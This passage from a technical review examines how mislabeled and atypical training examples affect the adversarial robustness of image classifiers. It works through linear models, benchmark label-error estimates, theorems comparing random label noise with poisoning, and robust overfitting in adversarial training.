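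The choice of baseline matters more in this example. Hao and Zhang ask whether fitting makes the weights longer than the true ones, while Donhauser and colleagues ask whether a model that fits less closely would do better. If the adversary can move the input in any direction, the interpolator's risk is about 1.07 and the halved model's is about 0.97, so halving the weights helps under either kind of attack. Hao and Zhang's remark holds if robust means having bounded sensitivity, but it does not mean that exact fitting is best.

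Hao and Zhang also describe Donhauser and colleagues' effect as mild, and the formula supports this. At a budget of 0.4, the noiseless interpolator's robust risk never exceeds about 1.10, whatever the ratio of dimensions to examples. By contrast, in Hao and Zhang's theorem, fitted noise makes the adversarial risk grow without limit.

### Classifiers trained against an adversary

Donhauser and colleagues found a similar effect in classification with adversarial training. The inputs have the same distribution as before, but the label is now the sign of the first coordinate. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget and cannot change that coordinate. The classifier is linear and minimizes the logistic loss on perturbed training inputs, plus a ridge penalty.

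As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the classifier approaches the robust max-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector that satisfies

$$\min_{\delta}\;y_i\,\hat\theta^\top(x_i+\delta)\ge 1\quad\text{for every training example } i,$$

where the minimum runs over the allowed perturbations. It fits every training label even under attack. Gradient descent without a penalty also converges to this solution if training continues long enough.

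With 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions and a perturbation budget of 0.1, ridge regularization and early stopping both gave lower standard and robust risks than the max-margin solution. The risks kept rising as the ridge penalty shrank well below the level at which the classifier fitted every perturbed example. The damage in this experiment therefore depends on how far training pushes the margin, not only on whether the classifier fits the data exactly.

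Ordinary adversarial training could have introduced label noise. An adversary that can change the first coordinate by 0.1 can push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, which makes their labels wrong. Donhauser and colleagues therefore also trained with perturbations that don't change the first coordinate, so every perturbed example kept a correct label. The two methods gave similar robust risks, and the max-margin solution was still worse than a regularized one.

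Donhauser and colleagues proved a theorem that gives the limits of both risks as n and d grow together while the budget shrinks like 1/√d. The limits depend on the solution of an optimization problem with a few unknowns. That solution has no simple formula, so they computed it numerically and found that a penalty of 1 gave a lower robust risk than the max-margin solution.

Their explanation of the result is a conjecture supported by simulations. The ℓ∞ adversary can change every coordinate except the first by up to its budget, so it can lower the classifier's score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights on those coordinates. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 8,000 coordinates, its absolute weights add up to about 89. A budget of 0.1 can then shift the score by 8.9, while scores are typically around 1. The true classifier has all its weight on the first coordinate,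 so the adversary cannot shift its score.

The max-margin solution spreads its weights because it maximizes the margin on the hardest training examples. Among 1,000 inputs, the one closest to the true boundary has a first coordinate of only about 0.001, so the true classifier gets it right by a tiny margin. Adding a small multiple of that input to the weights increases this margin. In high dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so adding one barely changes the margins on the others, but every addition puts weight on thousands of irrelevant coordinates. A larger ridge penalty makes the average margin matter more than the smallest, which favors weights closer to the true ones.

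The effect also depends on the norm. When Donhauser and colleagues trained and tested with ℓ2 perturbations, ridge regularization made almost no difference. They had expected this, because an ℓ2 adversary does not penalize spreading weights over many coordinates.

### Early stopping on cleaned digits

Donhauser and colleagues used the 1s and 3s from MNIST to test neural networks on data with as little noise as possible. They first trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units on the full training data and discarded every image that at least one network needed more than 100 epochs to fit. They then trained networks with one hidden layer on 2,000 of the remaining images and measured accuracy under a ten-step ℓ∞ attack.

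The networks were most robust before training ended, but the difference was modest. Donhauser and colleagues plot the gain in robust accuracy for networks with up to 10,000 hidden units on an axis that ends at five percentage points.

This is weaker evidence than the linear results. The best point in training can never be worse than the last one, so random variation alone would produce some gain. The cleaning probably removed most wrong labels, but nobody checked the remaining labels by hand. It also removed correctly labeled images that were hard to fit, so the experiment provides little evidence about a clean dataset that still contains atypical examples. Larger networks show a similar decline late in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) countered it with early stopping in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

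### When wrong labels lower the risk

If the max-margin solution is harmful, anything that keeps a classifier from reaching it might help, even wrong labels. Donhauser and colleagues flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels in the problem with 1,000 examples and 8,000 dimensions. They used adversarial training without a ridge penalty and averaged the results over five datasets.

With only a few flipped labels, the classifier could still fit every label under attack, and its training loss went to zero. When more labels were flipped, no linear classifier could fit every perturbed example, so the training loss stayed above zero, and moderate amounts of noise gave a lower robust risk than training on entirely correct labels.

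This is consistent with the covering theorems and the experiments with added noise, in which the damage comes from wrong labels that the model has fitted. Here the improvement begins when the classifier can no longer fit all the wrong labels, which then act as a crude form of regularization. Unrestricted training perturbations had the same effect when the budget was large enough to prevent an exact fit.

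Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding wrong labels. At every noise level they tried, the classifier with the best ridge penalty had a lower robust risk than the unregularized one. They chose that penalty using the true risk, which a practitioner would have to estimate on held-out data.

### Separating noise from exact fitting

In the regression example with four dimensions per training example, the ridge theorem implies that adding noise of variance 0.2 to the training outputs nearly triples how much exact fitting raises robust risk. When the outputs are correct, the minimum-norm interpolator has a robust risk of 1.02, compared with 0.96 for the best ridge model. The noise raises these risks to 1.15 and 0.98, so the gap grows from about 0.06 to about 0.17.

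Noise makes a far greater difference when overfitting is benign. In the earlier example with one strong direction and 100,000 weak ones, nearly all the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise. Fitting noise of variance 1 gave the weak weights a squared length of about 100. Without the noise, it would be about 0.01, and an adversary with a budget of 0.1 could do almost no harm.

The remaining harm on clean data comes from which exact fit the training method selects. In both the regression and the classification problem, the true weights fit every training example and have zero robust risk. Training doesn't find them because it selects for small weights or a large margin. For smooth regression functions, too, the extra adversarial risk that Peng and Yang found for the best possible interpolator disappears when there is no noise.

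Without noise, enough data also removes the harm to robustness, whereas in the curse of sample size more data adds to it. The linear interpolator recovers the true weights exactly once there are as many examples as dimensions, and its robust risk drops to zero.

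## How much of the vulnerability on clean benchmarks comes from label noise

In a linear model, one can delete the noise from the formula and recalculate the risk. The equivalent for MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet would be to correct the wrong labels and retrain the network. The fall in adversarial risk would be label noise's share of the vulnerability. No one appears to have published this experiment for ordinary training, but one can still estimate the share roughly from the number of wrong labels in each dataset and from an experiment with real mistakes by human annotators.

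### Why the share depends on the budget

Let f be a network trained on the original labels, and f_c one trained the same way after someone has corrected every wrong label. At a budget of ρ, the share is

$$\text{share}(\rho)=\frac{\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f)-\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f_c)}{\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f)}.$$

Ordinary networks fail on almost every image at the perturbation budgets researchers usually test, as they did under Nakkiran's PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A network trained on corrected labels would probably fail almost as often, so the share of failures attributed to label noise at this budget would be close to zero even if correcting the labels had made the network more robust.

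Suppose an image's distance to the nearest error follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 0.002 for f and 0.0025 for f_c. At a budget of 0.001, the adversary succeeds on 39% of images against f and 33% against f_c, so label noise accounts for about a sixth of the adversarial risk. At 0.004, or about 1/255, the success rates are 86% and 80%, and label noise accounts for about a thirteenth. At 8/255, both networks fail on practically every image. Correcting the labels moved errors 25% farther away on average, but only an attack with a small budget would detect the difference.

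The shares of different causes also need not add up to 100%. Adversarial risk counts an image if at least one harmful perturbation exists. If an adversary can fool the network on an image through either a fitted wrong label or a fragile feature, correcting the label leaves the image vulnerable. A small share for label noise therefore means that correcting wrong labels would protect few images, though those labels may still create many errors.

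### How many benchmark labels are wrong

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), provides the most widely comparable estimates of label noise. They compared each test image's given label with the prediction of a model that had not trained on that image, and flagged the labels that looked least plausible. Five paid workers then chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither for each flagged image. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it.

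| Dataset | Images checked by the model | Flagged | Counted as errors | Error rate | Errors with an agreed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

These rates may be too low, because nobody checked the images that the model did not flag. But they also include many images with no clear right answer. For 32 of the 54 errors in CIFAR-10, no option won a majority of the workers' votes. For 597 of the errors in ImageNet, most workers saw both the given class and the suggested one in the image, so the given label was incomplete rather than wrong.

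Estimates of label noise in ImageNet vary widely with the method. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, a third of the images show more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show none. The single true label in the definition of adversarial risk therefore does not always exist. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) uses a much stricter test and reports that no annotator saw the labeled object in 150 of 10,000 images, or 1.5%.

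A network fits the training labels, though, and researchers know less about errors in those. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) shows mislabeled images in the CIFAR-100 training set. Sanyal and colleagues found some in MNIST and CIFAR-10 among the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified. These searches find examples but don't measure the error rate. If the training sets are as noisy as the test sets in the table, about 90 of the 60,000 training labels in MNIST are wrong, 270 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and 2,900 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100.

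Wrong test labels complicate the measurement too. On CIFAR-100, a classifier that labeled every image correctly would still have a measured error of almost 6%. Northcutt and colleagues also found that on the mislabeled test images, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. The larger networks had evidently learned some of the annotators' habits. A network trained on corrected labels would lose the credit for matching wrong test labels, so a fair measurement of how much vulnerability comes from label noise requires corrected test labels as well.

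### Human mistakes and random flips at the same rate

Paleka and Sanyal's experiment comes closest to measuring how much of the vulnerability comes from label noise. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that Jiaheng Wei and colleagues had paid people to relabel. About 9% of the labels are wrong in the CIFAR-10 version, where each label is the majority vote of three annotators, and about 40% are wrong in the CIFAR-100 version.

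For each dataset, they trained ResNet34 networks to fit three sets of labels exactly: the original labels, the human labels, and labels with uniform noise at the same rate as the human labels. They then attacked the networks with PGD at a range of ℓ∞ budgets. On both datasets, uniform noise reduced robustness more than human noise did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

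The network with uniform noise had higher adversarial error than the other two at the same budgets, so there was room for human noise to raise the error noticeably. It is therefore unlikely that the two networks looked alike only because both were already failing on most images.

If about 4,500 human mistakes barely reduce robustness on CIFAR-10, the 270 or so in the original labels should matter even less. How much less depends on how damage grows with the noise rate. Suppose that at some budget the networks trained on human and original labels differ by five percentage points of adversarial error. The experiment compares a noise rate of 9% with one of about 0.54%, so if damage is proportional to the rate, the original mistakes cause

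$$5\times\frac{0.54}{9-0.54}\approx 0.3$$

points. The first few wrong labels may do more harm than later ones, as in the example with ten balls, where a noise rate of 1% already exposes 63% of inputs and 5% exposes 99%. If damage grows with the square root of the rate, the original mistakes cause about 1.6 points. Either figure would be a small part of the vulnerability at a budget where most attacks succeed.

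This estimate has several weak points. Paleka and Sanyal call the network trained on the original labels clean, but it also fitted the mistakes in those labels, so the experiment cannot show directly how much those mistakes add to its vulnerability. The original mistakes may also differ from the new annotators' mistakes, because they survived whatever checks the makers of CIFAR-10 applied. The result comes from one architecture, and the paper presents it as curves without stating the size of the gap.

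The inference is even weaker for other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the original labels have about a seventh of the error rate of the human-noise labels, compared with a seventeenth on CIFAR-10, and Paleka and Sanyal do not describe the human-noise network as nearly as robust as the clean one. They did not test ImageNet, whose label error rate may be 6% or 12%. MNIST has so few wrong labels that they probably cause little of the vulnerability, but this is also an extrapolation.

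### Why mistakes on unusual images do less harm

Human and uniform noise differ in which images get wrong labels and in which wrong labels they get. People tend to confuse similar classes. For example, *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) notes that annotators are more likely to call a dog a deer than an airplane. The paper measures how much information each training example adds to a network's weights. In the relabeled version of CIFAR-10, mislabeled images added more information than correctly labeled ones. The difference was smaller than for randomly flipped labels, which suggests that a network has to change less to fit a plausible mistake.

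Paleka and Sanyal emphasize which images annotators mislabel, and their evidence is that these images have higher memorization scores. Because a wrong label raises the score of even an ordinary image, this supports their explanation only if the scores come from models trained on the original labels, as Feldman and Zhang's scores did.

Their Proposition 6 shows that location alone can make label noise harmless. Inputs lie on a line in A + B separate intervals, each of length 1/2, and the true label is always 0. Half of the probability is spread over the first A intervals, which hold the common inputs, and half over the other B, which are far more numerous, so each is rarely sampled. One training set has uniform noise at rate η. The other has noise only among the rare inputs, at rate 2η, so both have the same expected number of wrong labels.

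With A = 10, B = 100,000, a noise rate of 5%, a budget of 0.1 and 10,000 training examples, about 500 examples are mislabeled. If the noise is uniform, each common interval contains about 25 mislabeled examples, and practically every common input is within 0.1 of one. Any classifier that fits the labels exactly therefore has an adversarial risk of about 50%.

When all 500 wrong labels fall on rare inputs, each one can expose at most the interval it lies in, which holds one input in 200,000. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabeled points then has an adversarial risk of at most

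$$\frac{500}{200{,}000}=0.25\%.$$

In general, the proposition guarantees that every exact fit to the uniform noise has a constant adversarial risk once the size of the training set is proportional to A, up to logarithmic factors. For the noise on rare inputs, it guarantees that some exact fit has an adversarial risk of order A/B.

The word "some" matters because a trained network may be a much worse fit than the best one. The networks in the earlier experiments with added noise made errors far from any mislabeled image. If a network extended a rare image's wrong label to common images, the rare image's rarity would offer no protection.

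Attacks can also move inputs out of regions where the data are dense. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports that adversarial examples are common in sparse regions, where models have too few examples to learn accurate boundaries, and describes an attack that deliberately moves inputs toward lower density. In Proposition 6, the adversary cannot move a common input to a rare interval because the gaps between intervals are wider than its perturbation budget. Photographs may not be separated by such gaps. The proposition therefore explains how human label noise could be nearly harmless, but the evidence that it is comes from the CIFAR-10 experiment.

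### How close uniform noise comes to the worst case

In the example with intervals, an attacker who could choose where to put the wrong labels would do hardly more damage than random placement. Three well-placed wrong labels make a whole common interval vulnerable, so 30 are enough for all ten. The attacker would put the other 470 in rare intervals, where they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the adversarial risk.

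Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 5, the comparison of random flips with chosen ones mentioned earlier, gives a general version. Let P_ρ be the largest share of inputs that an attacker, whom they call the poisoner, can expose at budget ρ by adding N = ηm mislabeled points to a training set of total size m. Uniform noise instead flips each label in a training set of size T with probability η, and U_{2ρ} is the share of inputs within 2ρ of a flipped point. The theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

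$$U_{2\rho}\ge\tfrac12 P_\rho\qquad\text{if}\qquad T\ge\frac{2N}{\eta\,P_\rho}\log\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

The proof follows that of the covering theorem, with the poisoner's points as the centers of N balls of radius ρ. One can again discard the sparsest balls and keep half of the exposed inputs. A training set of size T then very probably has a randomly flipped label in each remaining ball. That label can be anywhere in the ball, up to 2ρ from an input on the far side, so the theorem doubles the budget. The logarithm appears because random samples have to hit every ball, including the last few.

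Paleka and Sanyal conclude that uniform noise is almost as harmful as poisoning. Their theorem supports this up to constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large. Suppose a poisoner can expose half of all inputs with 500 wrong labels in a training set of 50,000. To guarantee with 95% confidence that uniform noise at the same 1% rate exposes a quarter of all inputs at twice the perturbation budget, the theorem requires about 1.8 million training examples, about 18,000 of them mislabeled. As with the covering theorems, the true requirement may be much lower.

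Experiments with injected label noise probably overstate the adversarial vulnerability that the same number of human labeling mistakes would cause. The noise that researchers usually inject is close to the most harmful kind for its rate, at least as measured by the number of inputs within reach of a mislabeled point. Human mistakes in benchmarks tend to occur where few inputs are within reach.

### Atypical examples with correct labels

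Fitting a correctly labeled atypical example also changes how a network classifies nearby inputs. By the reasoning of Proposition 6, this should do little harm if few inputs lie nearby. An exception would be an atypical example that resembles another class. If an image of a dog lies close to many images of cats, fitting its correct label could leave those cat images as vulnerable as fitting a mislabeled cat would.

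According to the survey by Li and colleagues, Xu and colleagues drew a similar distinction between atypical examples in their work on adversarial training. Memorizing the ones they call benign raised ordinary accuracy and had little effect on robustness, while memorizing the harmful ones made the network worse on typical images.

The human-noise experiment cannot measure how much fitting atypical images reduces robustness, because all the networks fitted them. The network trained on the original labels learned mostly correct labels for the images that later confused annotators, while the human-noise network learned wrong labels for the same images. Their similar robustness suggests only that the choice of label for these images makes little difference. Measuring the effect of fitting them at all requires training a network without them.

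In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) removed images with doubtful labels from MNIST and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, then trained new networks on the rest in the ordinary way. In one method, they trained a network on digits from 340 computer fonts and discarded the MNIST images whose labels it gave low confidence. In the other, they trained a network on the full dataset and discarded the training images whose labels it gave the lowest confidence.

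The new networks were more robust, and stricter filters helped more. After the strictest filter on MNIST, a network classified more than 92.6% of images correctly under a five-step gradient attack. A stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, also needed larger changes on average. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell but stayed above 95% on MNIST. On SVHN, it dropped from 94.3% to 93.7% with the mildest filter and to 89.4% with the strictest.

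Removing wrong labels cannot explain most of these gains. When Liu and colleagues used the network trained on all of MNIST, their mildest filter discarded 3,565 images, about 40 times the estimated number of wrong labels, and the strictest discarded 59% of the training set, so nearly all of the discarded images must have had correct labels. The method may also have kept some wrong labels, because a network that has memorized a mistake can be very confident in it. Removing the images nearest to other classes also widens the gap between classes, which could improve robustness whether or not the labels were right.

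*Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that models trained on 5,000 typical images were twice as robust as models trained on 5,000 outliers, on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Because the training sets were the same size, the amount of data cannot explain the difference. There was no significant difference on MNIST, which makes it harder to attribute Liu and colleagues' MNIST result to atypical examples alone.

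Even if all of the roughly 270 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 were in the outlier set, they would make up only about 5% of it, so atypical images with correct labels could plausibly cause much of the difference. But training a network only on outliers, with no ordinary examples of any class, is very different from training it on outliers along with everything else. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how much removing the outliers from a normal training set would improve robustness.

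*Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) report that removing low-quality or hard examples can also help in adversarial training. In the second paper, the gain shrank as the training budget fell, so it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

### Whether correcting the labels would be enough

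Sanyal and colleagues state that removing noisy labels is not enough for robustness, but they do not test this by removing the noisy labels from a benchmark and retraining. They also remark, directly after their theorem on label noise, that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise would make them, but they give no measurement to support this.

The support for the statement is indirect. The example on the integer grid proves that a linear classifier can be vulnerable even when every label is correct. Three networks of different sizes, trained on colored blobs in the plane without label noise, learned boundaries that were much simpler than the nearest-neighbor rule's and ran closer to the data. These examples show that clean labels do not guarantee robustness, but the data are artificial.

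Their evidence from real images is that training with finer labels improves robustness. Besides CIFAR-100, they tested a subset of ImageNet with 77,237 training images, in which 60 kinds of object form ten broad classes. Training on the 60 kinds again gave a more robust classifier for the ten classes. Like the CIFAR-100 result, this points to a cause other than label noise, but it does not measure how much vulnerability would remain after correcting the wrong labels.

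Other experiments provide stronger evidence. A network trained in the ordinary way on Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 was much more robust than one trained on the original, even though the rebuilt version kept all of the labeling mistakes. If adding thousands of human labeling mistakes to CIFAR-10 makes a network only slightly less robust, correcting a few hundred is very unlikely to make it robust.

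## Must a robust model leave noisy and atypical examples unfitted?

Correcting wrong labels before training keeps a network from fitting them. A training method that did not fit wrong labels would have the same effect without anyone having to find them. Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training partly works this way, which would help explain both its robustness and its lower accuracy on ordinary images. But other researchers have found that adversarial training can fit a great deal of noise, in some cases with little loss of robustness.

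### What adversarial training leaves out

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained convolutional networks on the altered data. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 left 997 training examples misclassified, and 994 of them came from the relabeled 15%.

Adversarial training therefore resists wrong labels far more than correct ones. Even so, about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels here were wrong, and the adversarially trained network fitted at least 7,100 of those. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robust training ignores noisy labels, but this network ignored only about an eighth of them. They do not report how robust it was, so the experiment does not show whether fitting the rest made it less robust.

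They also identified mislabeled training images already present in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks fitted all of these images, and adversarially trained networks fitted none. But the search covered only images that adversarially trained networks got wrong, so it would have missed any mislabeled images that those networks fitted.

The table gives accuracy on unperturbed images for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ2 budgets. The last column converts training accuracy into a number of images.

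| Training budget | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 1,385 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 6,985 |

The whole training set has an estimated 270 wrong labels, so at least 80% of the images missed at a budget of 0.25 have correct labels, as do at least 96% of those missed at 1.0. The images that ordinary training fits and adversarial training misses also have higher memorization scores than their classes as a whole. Adversarial training leaves both atypical and mislabeled examples unfitted, and on CIFAR-10 the atypical ones are far more numerous.

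### The price on atypical test images

An atypical test image may have only one or two similar images in the training set, and a network that leaves those unfitted has nothing else to learn the right answer from. To find such cases, Sanyal and colleagues took test images that an adversarially trained network got wrong and an ordinary one got right. For each test image, they searched for a close visual match among the ten most influential training images that the adversarially trained network also got wrong. The most influential images were those whose presence in training most raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly. In the pairs they found, the two images look nearly alike and differ from the rest of their class.

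These hand-picked pairs show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how much it lowers accuracy. The mechanism probably explains only part of the 13.6 points of test accuracy lost at a budget of 1.0. Removing the most memorized third of ImageNet lowered the accuracy of Feldman and Zhang's models by only 3.4 points. An adversarially trained network also can't rely on fragile features that help on ordinary images.

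To study atypical examples separately from wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues spread correctly labeled two-dimensional data over circles of different sizes, each belonging entirely to one class. Ordinary networks classified all the circles correctly, but their boundaries ran very close to many of them. Adversarially trained networks did not fit the smallest circles, but their boundaries stayed farther from the larger ones.

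Fitting atypical examples does not seem to make a network more robust on similar test images. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) tests this on CIFAR-100, counting the 40% of images with memorization scores above 0.15 as atypical. Two adversarially trained networks fitted practically all of the atypical training images without an attack, and about 80% and 100% of them under attack, so adversarial training does not always leave such images unfitted. Accuracy on atypical test images rose to about 40% without an attack but hardly improved under one. Leaving atypical examples unfitted therefore reduces ordinary accuracy but barely reduces robustness.

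### Fitting random labels under attack

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a large network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Standard adversarial training failed to converge. The result was different with TRADES, a variant that minimizes

$$\sum_i\Big[L(f(x_i),y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}D\big(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

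where D measures how much the predicted probabilities change under perturbation and β sets the weight of this term. TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy on the random labels, both with and without an attack.

The difference comes from the order in which the two methods fit the data. TRADES has a separate loss on unperturbed images, and in the first 25 epochs its accuracy on them rose while its accuracy under attack did not. Standard adversarial training has to fit perturbed images from the start, and the perturbations change whenever the weights change. Dong, Xu and colleagues prove that a small change in the weights can therefore alter the gradient much more than in ordinary training. To test this explanation, they gradually replaced the ordinary loss with the adversarial one during training. The network then fitted the random labels under standard adversarial training too.

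The earlier failure therefore came from optimization, not from a conflict between label noise and robustness at the training images. Judging by PGD attacks, a network can give the assigned label, right or wrong, at nearly every point within 8/255 of nearly every training image. This is possible only if images with different labels are almost always more than 16/255 apart at some pixel.

Despite this result, fitted noise can still do harm on fresh images. With entirely random labels, there is no true pattern to be robust about. When Dong, Xu and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the amount of noise. But the result does show that wrong labels in CIFAR-10 do not force a network to be fragile close to its training images, so any fragility there must come from how ordinary training fits those labels.

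### When there is room to fit noise

According to the covering theorems, a model that is robust on most inputs must leave some wrong labels unfitted if the training data are dense enough. The results on random labels are compatible with this because photographs are far apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets. A model that reproduces a wrong label at a training point z can still be right everywhere within ρ of a new input x from the same class, as long as x and z are more than ρ apart. Adversarial training also pushes the model to give the wrong label at every point within ρ of z, so x and z must then be more than 2ρ apart.

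In high dimensions, this much room is easy to find. Chen and colleagues study two classes centered at μ and −μ, with independent noise of roughly unit variance in each of d coordinates. They flip a small share of the n training labels and train a linear classifier adversarially. If d is at least of the order of both n‖μ‖² and n² log n, the classifier fits every label. For a moderate ℓ2 budget and long training, its adversarial risk, measured against the clean labels, is at most

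$$\exp\left(-C'\left(\frac{\|\mu\|^2-4\rho\|\mu\|}{(C''+\rho)\sqrt d}-\rho\right)^2\right)$$

for constants C′ and C″, as long as the expression inside the square is positive. (Their own bound adds η because they count errors against noisy test labels.) The bound tends to zero if ρ stays fixed and ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4).

For example, suppose there are 20 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, two of them mislabeled, and the class centers are 15 from the origin. Any two examples are about 140 apart. Training converges to a classifier that adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, with somewhat more weight on the two mislabeled ones. Each input contributes so much to its own score that the classifier reproduces all 20 labels. A new input is about 6.2 from the decision boundary on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so an adversary who can move it by at most 2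 almost never succeeds. With all labels correct, the average distance would be about 8.4, so fitting 10% wrong labels reduces robustness here but leaves most of it.

The theorem also covers ordinary training when perturbations are measured in ℓ2. An ℓ2 attack lowers the score of every training example by the same amount, ρ times the length of the weight vector, so the direction with the largest margin is the same with and without an attack. Gradient descent converges to that direction in both cases. Under other norms, ordinary and adversarial training can converge to different directions.

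Distance between examples does not guarantee robustness. The earlier classifier with 100,000 weak directions failed under perturbations far smaller than the distance between its inputs. Chen and colleagues' conditions also require a class signal strong enough that the weights that fit the noise do not overwhelm it.

Experiments testing the theory used 50 training examples, 10% of them mislabeled, and the classifiers fitted every label. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, the adversarial risk fell toward the noise rate, the lowest risk possible on noisy test labels, as the dimension grew. When ‖μ‖ was only d^0.2, the risk fell at first and then rose. Networks with one hidden layer behaved similarly.

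Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer, a network that computes how much weight to give each patch of an image. One patch contains a class signal of length ‖μ‖, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the signal is strong enough and the budget per patch is below a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, the training loss under attack can become arbitrarily small while the adversarial risk is at most

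$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\rho)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Near the upper end of this range of budgets, the patch weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The noise in this setting is in the patches, and every label is correct. The theorem therefore extends benign overfitting under attack to transformers, but it does not show that they can safely fit wrong labels.

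### Robust overfitting

In practice, adversarial training often becomes harmful if it continues long enough. In 2020, Rice and colleagues found that test error under attack is lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rises while training error keeps falling. The table gives their test errors under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
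|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping was the best of the remedies tested, which included weight penalties and data augmentation. With it, standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 matched the 43.4% robust error that the inventors of TRADES had reported for their method.

Ordinary test accuracy can hide this damage. In a later CIFAR-10 experiment from *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), accuracy under a strong combination of attacks fell from a peak of 47.4% to 41.4% by the end of training, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 82.7% to 84.9%.

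The decline begins when the network starts to fit hard examples. Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network had misclassified them during training. After the learning rate dropped, training accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed the same. Training accuracy under attack on the 10,000 hardest began to rise just as test accuracy under attack began to fall.

### Whether the perturbation makes the label wrong

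Dong, Liu and Shang attribute robust overfitting to label noise that adversarial training itself creates. The training perturbs an image but keeps its original label, even though the perturbation may have changed what the image plausibly shows. They treat an input's true label as a set of probabilities, one for each class. If a perturbation turns an image that is certainly a dog into one that is a dog with 90% probability, they count the label "dog" as wrong 10% of the time.

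Let q be the average true probability of the given labels before any perturbation. If the true probabilities generate the perturbation, the noise rate in the perturbed training set is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

$$\frac{\rho}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\rho^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where L limits how fast the true probability of the given label changes with the input, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature near the training inputs. For small budgets, the bound increases with ρ and with the ambiguity of the data. This matches the observation that robust overfitting disappears at small budgets and on images that models find easy.

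The theorem implies nothing when each image has only one possible label, because then q = 1 and the bound is negative. Its label noise also differs from the wrong labels in the covering theorems. An image that is a dog with probability 90% should still be classified as "dog", so that label is overconfident but not wrong.

The experiments support the account better than the theorem does. Dong, Liu and Shang used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran standard training on the fixed result. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose. This pattern did not appear with the original images, or with Gaussian noise as large as 80/255. Overfitting therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation and not just its size. This may be because adversarial perturbations contain the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found, so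 the original label conflicts with part of the image for a network that uses those features.

Softer labels also help. Dong, Liu and Shang replaced each label with a mixture of the original and the probabilities predicted by an earlier adversarially trained network, adjusted to match a validation set. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy then peaked at 49.1% and ended at 48.8%, so the fall shrank from six points to 0.3. Dong, Xu and colleagues independently reached a similar diagnosis and added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to its own running average, which reduced the fall from 5.9 points to 1.0. Unlike Sanyal and colleagues, they explicitly do not claim that the dataset's original labels are wrong.

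Neither account explains the vulnerability of ordinary networks. Ordinary training does not perturb its inputs, so it creates no noise of this kind.

### Pruning and smoothing hard examples

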